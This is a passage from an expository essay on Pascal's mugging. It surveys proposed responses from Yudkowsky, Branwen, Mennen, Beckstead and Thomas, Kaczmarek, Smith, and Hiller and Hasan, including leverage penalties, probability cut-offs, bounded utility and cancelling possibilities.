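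In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but said that neither a bell curve nor a log-normal curve (a bell curve for the logarithm of the value) is the right shape for muggings. Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the adjustment depends on the assumed spread. He took an estimate that a type of charity saves a life for $100 and assumed that only the best 5% of such charities do that well. A typical one then spends about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% span a ten-thousandfold range of cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span a tenfold range.

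Karnofsky doesn't claim to know the right prior. He warns that too strong a prior amounts to ignoring new evidence, and he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than his formula.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed another reason in an October 2007 comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. He suggested that whether huge numbers of people get hurt has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to cause. *Pascal's Muggle* develops this into a leverage penalty, a prior under which the probability of being able to affect a given number of people falls in proportion to that number.

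The penalty rests on a counting argument. Imagine a world of a million people in which each person's fate depends on at most ten major decisions, and at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. There are then at most 100 million links between a decision-maker and a person whose fate they help decide. Someone who is decisive for the whole population has a million of those links, so at most 100 people can be decisive for everyone. In general, someone picked at random has at most a 100/*N* chance of being decisive for *N* people.

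If the mugger's story is true, there are at least a googolplex people, and nearly all of them depend on someone else to save them. The agent should therefore be surprised to be one of the few who decide. This gives her a reason to doubt the story that doesn't depend on wanting to keep her wallet.

The argument counts people, so it doesn't directly cover Bostrom's version, in which Pascal gets all the happy days himself. One could count days instead, because only a few days in such a long life could determine all the rest. The writer Gwern Branwen points out in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that the argument fails if there are infinitely many people, since everyone could then be decisive for *N* others. Yudkowsky replies that if the argument fails only when infinity is involved, the problem may be infinity.

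Under the leverage penalty alone, an agent might give a probability of 1/*N* to saving *N* people, 1/(*N* + 1) to saving *N* + 1 people, and so on. Each possibility would then add one expected life, so the total would be infinite. The complexity prior can make the total finite by giving less weight to possibilities that take longer to describe. Yudkowsky therefore recommends using both penalties.

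Branwen thinks a 1/*N* prior is too pessimistic about ordinary large effects. Any success against global warming would affect the billions or trillions of people who live over the coming centuries, so an agent with this prior would have to start from odds of around one in a trillion that people today can do anything about it. How much those odds matter depends on how easily evidence can overcome them.

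### Branwen's linear prior

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also derives a probability that shrinks in proportion to the reward, but does so by considering which priors a mugger can exploit. If the probability shrinks more slowly, the mugger can make his offer attractive by promising more. If it shrinks faster, he can split his offer into many small ones. With *p* = 1/*Y*², for example, an agent refuses to pay $5 for a promise of $5,000, because her expected return is a fiftieth of a cent. But she pays a penny for a promise of $10, because her expected return is ten cents. After 500 such offers, she has paid $5 for promises totaling $5,000, the same deal she refused.

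Branwen says that splitting the offer gains the mugger nothing if the probability shrinks in exact proportion. This is true if the probability *p* depends on the ratio of the reward *Y* to the stake *c*, so that *p* = *kc*/*Y* for some constant *k*. The expected return is then *k* times the stake, so the agent accepts every offer if *k* is above 1 and none if it is below. But if *p* depends on the reward alone, the mugger can gain from splitting. With *p* = 1/*Y*, every offer has an expected return of $1, so the agent refuses the $5 deal but accepts all 500 penny deals.

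An agent whose *k* is too high will pay muggers at first. Branwen argues that each broken promise will lower *k* until it drops below 1, so the agent's losses are finite. But an agent who thinks a mugger has a one in a billion chance of being honest already expects him to break his promise, so she learns very little when he does. If she treats muggers as draws from a population with an unknown share of honest ones, bringing *k* down from 1.1 to 1 could take about 100 million broken promises, which would cost her $500 million at $5 each. If the reward is in another universe, she never sees a promise broken, so her *k* doesn't fall.

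Branwen also looks for an independent reason for the probability to shrink in proportion to the number. He suggests that 3↑↑↑↑3 is easy to describe only because our notation happens to suit it, and that its description might be as long as the number itself when averaged over all possible languages. This looks doubtful, because a translation program of fixed length can convert descriptions from one general-purpose programming language to another. The number may take somewhat longer to describe in an awkward language, but the extra length doesn't grow with the number.

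### When the sky opens

The leverage penalty lets the agent turn the mugger away. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky asks what she should do if the mugger then produces evidence and asks for his five dollars again. In this scenario, his clothes change into black robes with galaxies inside them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. People in the next street scream, so she isn't the only one who can see it.

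She refuses because she had put the probability of being able to help a googolplex people at about one in a googolplex, and a hole in the sky is far too little evidence to overcome that. He asks whether it would help if he rearranged the planets and waited for the observatories to confirm it, but that wouldn't be enough either. She is willing to believe that he is a Matrix Lord but remains absolutely confident that he won't save a googolplex people, so he gives up and vanishes. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

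A few days later, a colleague at her physics institute shows her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. If they are correct, our descendants could use dark energy to run enough computations to create about a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so everyone alive today has some influence over whether they exist. Even a ten-trillionth of the responsibility for them is, for practical purposes, responsibility for a googolplex people, so she concludes that the equations must be wrong.

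In this second case, nobody is trying to get anything out of her. She rejects a well-supported theory only because it would make her actions too important, and a mistake about physics could do more harm than a missed offer.

The severity of the problem depends on the stakes. If each bit of evidence doubles the odds, reaching about even odds takes log₂(1/prior) bits.

| Prior probability | Example | Evidence needed |
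|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | Affecting a trillion future people | 40 bits |
| 10⁻⁶⁸ | Being one of the early humans on whom 10⁸⁰ centuries of life depend | 226 bits |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Affecting a googol people | 332 bits |
| One in a googolplex | Affecting a googolplex people | about 3.3 googol bits |

The second row is Yudkowsky's estimate for our own situation, if we take that situation at face value. He supposes the reachable universe might one day hold around 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. If all of it depends on the 100 billion (10¹¹) people who have lived so far, and up to ten such groups could share in deciding each life, the prior is 10 × 10¹¹/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸.

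Someone can overcome a prior of 10⁻⁶⁸ by looking around. This takes about 226 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky says that about a megabit of visual information reaches the brain every second, so 226 bits arrive in less than a thousandth of a second. Much of that information is repetitive, but hardly anyone else in such a universe would have the experience of sitting in a room on Earth. Being one of the 10,000 people who do most to secure that future is ten million times less likely still, but overcoming that takes only about 23 more bits.

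But to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, the agent would have to watch for about 10⁸⁷ years, even if every bit that reached her brain were perfect evidence. Long before then, a random rearrangement of her neurons would better explain what she saw, because the chance that this produced the whole experience is greater than one in a googolplex.

The leverage penalty causes few false refusals at ordinary scales. An agent who uses it can still work on global warming or give to a charity that hopes to affect billions of people, if the evidence is good. She becomes impossible to convince only when the claimed number is so large that no possible experience could support it.

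### Paying in proportion to the evidence

Yudkowsky later noticed that an agent can keep the leverage penalty and still pay the mugger after seeing a hole open in the sky. Suppose her prior for saving *N* people is 1/*N*, and she sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L*. Her new probability is about *L*/*N*, and multiplying by *N* gives about *L* expected lives saved. If the evidence is a million to one, she expects to save a million lives, whether the mugger promised to save 3↑↑↑3 people or 3↑↑↑4. If the hole in the sky is evidence of a billion to one, she should hand over her five dollars for a billion expected lives, even though she remains practically certain that the mugger is lying.

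This does well at preventing false acceptances, because the mugger gains nothing by adding zeros to his promise and has to produce evidence instead. With no evidence, *L* is 1 and the offer still has an expected value of one life, which is excellent value for $5. The complexity penalty makes the offer worth much less. Suppose it makes the Matrix Lord's story a trillion times less likely, and the agent could save a life elsewhere for $5,000. Her $5 would buy a thousandth of a life there, so she should pay the mugger only if his evidence favors his story by at least a billion to one, which a street magician's tricks probably wouldn't.

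The compromise can still produce false refusals. With the same numbers, the agent would refuse a genuine Matrix Lord who provided billion-to-one evidence and then asked for $50, even though he could save 3↑↑↑3 people. The agent would also treat him exactly like a wizard who could save only a trillion, which is odd for someone who thinks every life matters equally.

Yudkowsky finds the reasoning too clever. It makes him nervous that the agent pays while claiming a probability of about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 that her money does any good. If the sky opened in front of him, he says, he would decide that his prior had been wrong and listen carefully to the mugger. More generally, he thinks that someone who gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence favoring it by ten billion to one should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was a mistake, rather than calmly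 move to 10⁻⁹⁰. His reason is that people with sound priors almost never see such strong evidence for a claim they considered so unlikely.

The imaginary mugger has a good reply, which is that if a hole in the sky would convince Yudkowsky, he must already think the story likely enough for that evidence to make it believable. Yudkowsky puts an absurdly generous limit of 10 to the power of 10²⁶ on the likelihood ratio of anything a person could see in a century. His present probability must then be at least 1 divided by that number, and multiplying it by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an unimaginably large expected return on five dollars. The mugger concludes that Yudkowsky should pay now, without seeing anything.

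The same problem arises for any fixed prior. To be convinced by evidence with a likelihood ratio of *L*, the agent needs a prior of roughly 1/*L* or more. To refuse the promise when there is no evidence for it, she needs a prior below *c*/*Y*. Once *Y* is larger than *c* × *L*, no prior meets both conditions. If she is sceptical enough to refuse every mugger who promises a huge payoff, then for some promises no evidence will convince her.

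Yudkowsky keeps his five dollars anyway and admits that this is logically incoherent. He defends it by pointing out that nobody has the computing power to work out everything their assumptions imply. A mathematician might give a theorem a 50% chance of following from her axioms, then see a helpful intermediate result and raise that to 91%. The axioms haven't changed, but she has learned more about what they imply. In the same way, Yudkowsky could learn that his prior was badly wrong by seeing a real hole in the sky, but not by hearing one described.

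In practice, this may avoid both errors better than any fixed prior, because he refuses the bare promise and pays once he has seen something astonishing. But he has no rule for how astonishing it must be before he abandons his prior, and a skilful enough illusionist might exploit that. He says the problem is still far from solved, though he can't think of anything better than combining the two penalties.

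### Doing without the penalty

Alex Mennen's *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty* rejects both the penalty and the assumption that makes it seem necessary, that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives. If an agent's utility has an upper limit, she doesn't need an extreme prior to refuse the mugger, so she can also accept her colleague's equations. Suppose no outcome could be worth more to her than saving a billion lives is now. If she thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger is telling the truth, his offer is worth at most a thousandth of a life to her.

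Limiting utility can also make an agent refuse genuine offers. Suppose the value of *n* people living good lives is 1 − 1/*n*², which can never exceed 1. Ten such people are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3 of them and a 10% chance of nobody is worth about 0.9, so the agent would rather have the ten for certain. This function levels off unrealistically early, but any upper limit leads to a similar choice at some larger number. The agent could turn down an offer that is very probably genuine because she already has nearly all the value she can have.

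Another reply is to keep the agent's values and ordinary probability estimates, but consider what a liar could gain. Before the sky opens, anyone can tell the mugger's story, and paying for it encourages more people to try. Afterwards, she is dealing with someone who can tear a hole in the sky and surely has easier ways to make five dollars. So she refuses at first and pays later, even if she suspects that she is dreaming. Both decisions are right. But unless she also has a leverage penalty or a limit on utility, a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 people will outweigh the harm of encouraging any number of liars.

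### Defending near-certain disbelief

One can also keep the penalty and defend the Muggle. At first sight, she seems to declare the mugger's claim practically impossible because she dislikes the action that maximizes expected value. Beliefs should come before decisions, and she appears to have reversed the order.

However, everyone needs some starting assumptions that evidence can't justify. Suppose an agent sees a coin land heads 99 times in a row. If she began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, the next toss is still 50–50, because the two remaining sequences are equally probable. To expect heads, she must have assumed from the start that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. She can't use past experience to prove this, because learning from experience already depends on it. If she may assume that the world is simple, perhaps she may also assume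 that the fate of a googolplex people doesn't depend on her choice.

This comparison doesn't prove much by itself, because the usefulness of assuming simplicity would equally support a rule that favours simple hypotheses but makes an exception for one complicated hypothesis that somebody likes. The counting argument gives the leverage penalty stronger support. Yudkowsky adds that a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people would contain far more people hallucinating that they could save everyone than people who really could. Nearly everyone who believed they could would be wrong, so a Muggle who refuses is almost always right.

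Her disbelief defeats the argument that she must pay because she can't rule out the mugger's claim, but it still allows her to believe in high stakes when there is evidence for them. For example, she can believe that a voter in a close election might have a one-in-*N* chance of deciding a result that affects *N* people, because elections are common.

The counting argument may even let the Muggle accept her colleague's equations, because it limits how many people can be decisive, not how many can exist. She could agree that the universe will contain a googolplex people and doubt only that she is one of the few whose actions determine whether they live. But she would then have to doubt that she is an early human on Earth, despite everything she sees around her.

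## Ignoring small or outlandish possibilities

An agent can refuse a mugger without having an extreme prior. She can grant that he has one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth and ignore that chance when she decides. The difficulty is finding a rule for what she may ignore. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal’s Mugger* offers two cases for testing such rules. In the first, Mugger, a shifty man asks Kaczmarek for his pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it, again in exchange for his pocket change, if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days.

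Kaczmarek would back away from the man and pay the warlord, and he thinks many people would do the same. A few people he asked would turn down both offers, but even they found it especially odd that anyone would be required to pay in Mugger. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so an agent who cares only about expected value has to treat them alike.

The odds in the two cases don't look equal. If it snowed at dawn in Los Angeles once in thirty years, the chance on a given morning would be about 1 in 11,000, and hardly anyone would give the spell odds that good. To make the odds equal, suppose the warlord wants snow on two dates she names, in different years, which has a chance of about 1 in 120 million, and a rather credulous agent gives the spell the same chance. If each offer would save ten million lives, each has an expected value of about a twelfth of a life.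 People who become less enthusiastic about the warlord's offer as the odds lengthen were probably responding partly to the odds. But many people would still see a difference between unlikely weather and magic.

### A cut-off for small probabilities

Under small-probability discounting, an agent treats every outcome below some probability as impossible and maximises expected value over the rest. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this in 2019. He called it Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested in 1714 that people should count very small probabilities as zero.

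The agent refuses both the mugger and the warlord if her cut-off is one in a million, and pays both if it is one in a billion. No cut-off can separate the two, because they have the same probability.

She also has to decide what counts as one outcome. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this with the risk of human extinction. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so a risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 1 in 5.3 billion per minute. With a cut-off of one in a billion, she would worry about extinction if she thought in centuries and ignore it if she thought in minutes. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives a more extreme example, in which someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so she would have to ignore them all.

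A swindler could exploit an agent who ignores small probabilities. Suppose she ignores any chance below one in a million, and a lottery draws one number out of two million. The swindler offers her a penny to promise him $1 million if number 1 comes up. She ignores the chance of losing and takes the penny. He then makes the same offer for each of the other numbers. By the end she has collected $20,000 and is certain to owe him $1 million. She could protect herself by adding up the risks from all her promises, but then she needs another rule for which risks to add together.

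The same thing can happen when a risk is spread over many people. If one person chosen at random out of two billion will die, each person's risk is below one in a billion, even though someone is certain to die. *Against the de minimis principle* argues that anyone who ignores sufficiently small risks will either ignore deaths like this one or need more information and computing power than ordinary people have.

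In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) adds that an agent who excludes a possibility stops caring how probable it is or how much is at stake in it. If she could choose between two free tickets with the same very small chance of winning, one for a dollar and the other for a cure for malaria, she would be indifferent.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair called tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and sets aside an outcome only if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cut-off. She uses those outcomes only to break ties. This deals with the two tickets, and it no longer matters whether she thinks in centuries or minutes, because she looks at the combined probability of all outcomes at least as extreme.

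Tail discounting gives strange results near the cut-off. If the cut-off is one in a million, she would rather save one life with a probability just above it than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. She also still can't tell the mugger from the warlord. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the idea, including this one, leads either to the long-shot bets it was meant to rule out or to circular preferences. Letting the cut-off vary with the context doesn't help.

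### Where the cut-off could go

The usual objection to a probability cut-off is that nobody can say why it should be at one number and not ten times higher or lower. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* at least gives a reason to set it below one in a million. People routinely guard or insure against risks of that size, so an agent who ignored them would neglect many ordinary precautions.

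A 2025 LessWrong discussion, *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, collects several more principled proposals. Kaj Sotala proposes ignoring an event if one would expect it to happen less than once in a lifetime, counting all the similar chances one will face. Someone who gets ten doubtful offers a year for fifty years would ignore any chance below 1 in 500. This has some appeal for an agent who doesn't want to spend her life on gambles she never wins. But if the benefits go to other people, it may not matter to her whether the win comes in her lifetime. Taken literally, the rule would also let her ignore a single 30% chance of being killed. She would need a lower cutoff for disasters, and any choice of cutoff would again be arbitrary.

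Christian Tarsney's proposal relies on how little anyone knows about the total amount of good in the universe. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose an agent only has to avoid dominated options. When she is very unsure about the total, many options with higher expected value also dominate, so she usually has to choose the option with the highest expected value. But if a huge payoff is improbable enough, the long shot doesn't dominate and she may turn it down. According to *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, Tarsney has suggested that this happens at around one in a billion in practice. This figure at least has an argument behind it, but the argument shows only that she may refuse below it, not whether she should.

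Both proposals treat the mugger and the warlord alike. A third proposal in the same discussion could separate them, because its cut-off depends on how well the agent knows the subject. People estimate tiny probabilities badly, especially on subjects they know little about. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can be 99.99% confident even that 53 is a prime number. An agent who has records of weather but not of magic could therefore take small probabilities seriously for weather and ignore them for magic.

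The discussion also includes an objection to considering only risks backed by plenty of evidence. Someone who did this would attend to a risk she puts at 0.1% and ignore one she puts at 5% by abstract reasoning, leaving her unprepared for every danger that is hard to study.

### A ceiling on value

The agent could instead keep all the probabilities and use a bounded utility function, as Mennen proposed, so that no outcome's value can exceed some ceiling. The ceiling she needs depends on how likely she thinks the mugger is to be honest. Suppose he wants $5 and she could save a life elsewhere for $5,000. If his chance of being honest is one in a quadrillion, a ceiling just below a trillion lives is enough to make her refuse. For our credulous agent, who puts the chance at 1 in 120 million, the ceiling would have to be below 120,000 lives. She would then see no great difference between a vaccine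 that saves 120,000 people and one that saves ten million. She would also refuse the warlord, since the stakes and odds are the same.

It isn't enough for each extra unit of reward to be worth less than the last. One participant in the thresholds discussion recommended the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a bet pays *k* times the stake with probability *p*, the best fraction of one's wealth to stake is

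*p* − (1 − *p*)/*k*.

The share of their wealth that a person would stake is never more than *p*, the probability that the mugger pays, however large the prize. Someone with $100,000 who thinks that probability is one in a trillion would stake at most a hundred-thousandth of a cent.

But the criterion comes from maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, and a logarithm has no upper limit. If the mugger insists on $5 or nothing, he can still make paying look better than refusing by promising about 10^22,000,000 times the stake. Threats are worse, because the logarithm of a number near zero is hugely negative. Another participant imagined a jealous god who demands $90,000 from someone with $100,000 and threatens to take practically everything if she refuses. If she followed the criterion, she would hand over the $90,000 even if the threat had only one chance in a trillion of being real.

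A third participant gave a reason for having a real ceiling on utilities. An agent who values one outcome a googolplex times as much as another would have to tell apart probabilities too fine for any physically possible computer, so her utilities shouldn't span a wider range than the probabilities she can handle. He suggested limiting both by the number of bits of evidence she has seen. However, a billion bits would allow a range of 2 to the power of a billion, or about 1 followed by 300 million zeros, which is too wide to exclude a mugger's offer that has one chance in a quadrillion of being genuine.

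Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling on value can lead an agent to turn down enormous benefits even when the offer is genuine. Suppose ten billion years of happy life is close to the ceiling, and the agent must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives her ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. She picks the first, giving up an even chance of an immensely longer life to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

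If the ceiling applies to the total good in the universe, her choices will also depend on what happens in places she can't affect. Lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty might add almost nothing to the total, because life in some distant galaxy has already brought it close to the ceiling.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. In their main example, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each for a ticket that is worth ten times as many years as the one before and is only 0.1% less likely to work.

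| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but a woman who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it implies that, for any sure reward and any probability above zero, having that probability of winning some large enough finite prize is better than the sure reward. They call it timid if it implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for even a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first. Her preferences are then intransitive, and someone could offer her a series of swaps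 that she would accept but that would leave her with the ticket she started with.

Maximising expected value with no ceiling is reckless, but adding a ceiling or discounting the tails makes the agent timid. An example shows why timidity is hard to accept. A machine has a 10% chance of working and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A new model is just as likely to work and saves 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it works, it develops a fault and saves only 999. The next model saves 100,000, or 998 with the fault. Each model is plainly better than the one before. After 1,000 improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and saves nobody if the fault occurs. Anyone who approved of every step has to agree that a large enough gain was worth lowering the chance of saving anyone from 10% to 9.9%.

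The result takes the probabilities as given. A mugger names the reward, but no one guarantees the odds that he will deliver it, and his credibility may fall by much more than 0.1% for every zero he adds. So an agent can reject most muggings without being timid. She has to choose among the result's three options only if she meets offers whose rewards grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

### Ignoring the outlandish

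Kaczmarek thinks we should decide which possibilities to ignore by how easily they could happen, rather than by how probable they are, as others do. He borrows the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's point that a very improbable event could still easily happen. A fair coin has only one chance in 1,024 of landing heads ten times in a row, but this could happen with the coin landing as coins ordinarily do. The mugger's spell could work only if Kaczmarek's understanding of the world were wrong.

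His first attempt at a rule let an agent ignore any possible world that was far enough from her best model of the actual one. Distance depended on how much she would have to change that model if the possible world were real, and changes to the laws of nature counted most. If invisible goblins pulled things to the ground in place of gravity, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still visit flowers, but the world would be distant because she would be wrong about something fundamental.

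He gave this up because people are often torn between models. Suppose an agent is evenly split between string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories in physics, and has built a machine that will destroy the world if she switches it on and string theory is true. The world's destruction has a distance of 1 under string theory and, say, 100 under loop quantum gravity, for an average of 50.5. If 50.5 were far enough to ignore, she could switch the machine on despite an even chance of ending the world.

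A second example goes wrong in another way. An agent gives three models probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and ignores anything with an average distance above 100.

| | Distance on model 1 (49%) | Distance on model 2 (49%) | Distance on model 3 (2%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 1 | 200 | 200 | 102.49 |
| Event B | 100 | 100 | 1 | 98.02 |
| Event C | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

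She may ignore A and C, each of which fits a model she thinks has nearly an even chance of being right. That leaves B, so she could bet everything she owns on B, which fits only a model she thinks has a 2% chance of being right.

Under his final rule, an agent may ignore an outcome if it occurs only in models that she barely believes and that together get a tiny share of her confidence. Their shares are combined so that she can't split one model into a thousand variants and dismiss them one at a time. Magic that saves people in another dimension occurs only in such models, so she may treat paying the mugger as a certain loss. Snow in Los Angeles occurs in the models she believes, so she has to work out the expected value of the warlord's offer.

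The rule copes with new evidence better than a very low prior does. An agent who starts by giving the mugger one chance in a trillion can ignore him. If a hole then opens in the sky and she counts it as billion-to-one evidence, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. She now believes in wizards enough that she has to take his offer seriously. An agent whose leverage penalty put the probability at one in a googolplex could never see enough evidence to reach that point. But under the rule, the offer's value may jump from nothing to everything she owns when its probability crosses the threshold, so a good illusionist only has to get her past it. Kaczmarek doesn't say how small a "tiny" share is, so the agent can't tell where the threshold is.

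The distinction between unlikely and outlandish also blurs at very long odds. A fair coin has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of landing heads fifty times in a row, and the laws of nature allow it. But the Pascal in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue says that if he saw fifty heads, he would worry that he was mad or living in a faulty simulation. His worry is reasonable, because when the ordinary explanation of an outcome is improbable enough, models that the agent scarcely believes may account for most of the outcome's probability.

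Kaczmarek's rule permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but doesn't require them to, and he points out a problem with this. Suppose two muggers offer someone equally outlandish bets, one with twice the reward. That person could ignore the larger reward, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. A rule that forbade counting either reward would prevent this mistake, but he leans towards letting people take a chance on fantastic outcomes if they want to.

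The philosopher Martin Smith had independently developed a similar rule, which Kaczmarek learned of only after submitting his paper. In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith identifies the risks one may ignore by how abnormal an event would be, meaning roughly how much it would call for a special explanation. Like Kaczmarek's rule, his doesn't identify these risks by their probability. According to *Three conceptions of risk*, the more abnormal an event would be, the lower its risk.

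The two accounts seem to differ on Moonshot. Kaczmarek reads Smith as letting an agent treat the chance of saving the children as zero, presumably because snow in Los Angeles would be abnormal even though the laws of nature allow it. Kaczmarek also suspects that his own rule works better when people are unsure what counts as normal.

One advantage of Smith's measure is that it doesn't matter whether the agent divides a risk into centuries or minutes. A disaster at some point in the century is no more abnormal than a disaster in the minute when it would be least surprising. Critics reply that risks ought to add up. Someone who drives every day for fifty years has more reason to think about crashes than someone who drives once, even if a crash would be just as abnormal on any trip. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) argues that a reinterpretation of his theory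 partly avoids such criticisms.

Neither rule shows whether the person making the offer is honest. Kaczmarek admits that the warlord could be lying and might dump the medicine in the ocean whether or not it snows. An agent who thought the warlord was 99% likely to cheat would have to divide the value of the offer by 100. Advance-fee scams resemble Moonshot in this respect. Rich people do die without close relatives, and lawyers do look for heirs, so the recipient can't dismiss the email as outlandish and has to judge whether the sender is honest.

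Kaczmarek claims only to have taken away one of the mugger's tactics, which is to enlarge the promise until its size makes up for its implausibility. He says that a mugger who keeps raising the reward must eventually claim something that no individual could do. This is plausible for money, since nobody could pay the $3↑↑↑3 offered for a lift to San Francisco in the thresholds discussion. When the reward is measured in lives, a mugger can raise the number a long way before he has to claim magical powers.

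### A mugger with plausible facts

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger shows him published estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, long enough for ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) more people to live. He then says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will wipe out humanity. He adds that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only vaccine that would work in time.

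Pascal gives the plague one chance in a billion of being real and, if it is, the story about the £2 one chance in a million of being true. The combined chance of saving ten quadrillion lives is one in a quadrillion, which works out to ten expected lives for the price of a beer. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway. That cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days if a life lasts 20,000 (the mugger mistakenly says 200), and Pascal buys the pint.

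Whether Kaczmarek's rule would have saved Pascal depends on how detailed a model of the world is. If a model covers only the laws of nature and the general course of history, the mugger's story fits models that Pascal firmly believes. Laboratories can make dangerous germs, firms have odd sidelines, and some fall behind on their bills. Pascal then has to take the story into account and buy the pint. If a model also covers what particular organisations are doing this week, the story occurs only in models that he scarcely believes, and he may ignore it. But the rule would then also let him ignore many surprises that turn out to be true, such as a billionaire's decision to give a local youth club $6.8 million without being asked. The first reading seems closer to what Kaczmarek intends, so his rule probably wouldn't have saved Pascal.

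The cruder rules do better here. A cut-off of one in a billion excludes a chance of one in a quadrillion. With a ceiling of 100 billion lives, the pint would be worth at most a ten-thousandth of a life, or about 40p if £4,000 saves a life elsewhere. Unlike Bostrom's Pascal, this Pascal can also check the offer by looking up the brewery, asking whether it makes vaccines and offering to pay the £2 straight into its account.

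Checking won't help with the mugger's last argument. He warns that from now on Pascal will face the same problem every waking moment, because every action carries some tiny risk of ending humanity's future. On the way to one shop, Pascal might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a rash mood, so perhaps the two risks balance. The mugger replies that having a story for each shop doesn't make the stories equally likely, and with stakes this high, even the smallest difference in likelihood determines which shop Pascal should choose.

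### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful version of Pascal's reply, modeled on the old objection to Pascal's wager that other gods might reward other beliefs. Late in their dialogue, a stranger points at the mugger's associates and asks Pascal how he knows that one of them won't give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet.

A possibility is salient, in their terms, once the agent has included it in her calculation. The mugger makes one remote reward for paying salient and leaves out all the equally remote rewards for refusing. If each reward for paying is matched by an equally large and equally probable reward for refusing, she can ignore both. She ignores them because they cancel out, not because they are improbable, so she needs no probability cut-off and can go on maximising expected value.

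The reply applies only where she has no reason to favour either side. Driving a car is more likely to add slightly to the harm from climate change than to reduce it, so she should count that harm however small it is. The mugger tries to exploit the reply by pointing out that he might knock Pascal out at any one of countless moments, each with a tiny probability. Pascal steps away, though he could ignore all those moments if smallness were the test, because stepping away makes a blow less likely at every one of them and nothing offsets that.

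The verdicts in both cases are the ones most people want. An agent can imagine wizards who reward people for refusing as easily as wizards who reward them for paying. In Moonshot, she has some reason to think the warlord will release the medicine if she pays and it snows, but no similar reason to think this will happen if she refuses.

The mugger protests that he has given his word, which ought to count for something. Hiller and Hasan answer that his word shouldn't raise Pascal's confidence in the story, since it comes with a request for a wallet. But this reply only addresses whether the mugger has the powers he claims. The possible rewards for paying and for refusing cancel out only if a man who did have such powers would be exactly as likely to reward a refusal as a payment. The mugger's promise may not be evidence that he has powers, but if he has them, it is presumably some guide to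 how he will use them.

Even a slight reason to think the mugger would reward payment rather than refusal can be enough to favor paying. Suppose the chance that he has the powers he claims is 10⁻²⁰, and that if he has them, he would reward payment with probability 51% and refusal with probability 49%. Paying then raises the chance of the reward by 2 × 10⁻²². If he has promised 10³⁰ happy days, that difference is worth 200 million happy days in expectation. But one could also argue that he is more likely to reward refusal, since a being who can do anything and still asks for a wallet may be testing whether people can resist a bribe.

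Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, makes the same objection to similar arguments about infinite value. He says it would be "suspiciously convenient" if the probabilities balanced exactly in every case. Hiller and Hasan claim only that Pascal, with what he knows, has no reason to expect more from one side than from the other, not that the probabilities objectively balance. This is plausible for all the imaginary wizards before anyone speaks. After the mugger has spoken, Pascal has one specific reason to pay and several vague reasons to refuse, and he can't weigh them to twenty decimal places. If he can't tell which are stronger, he may well be allowed to keep his wallet, but then he would seem equally free to hand it over.

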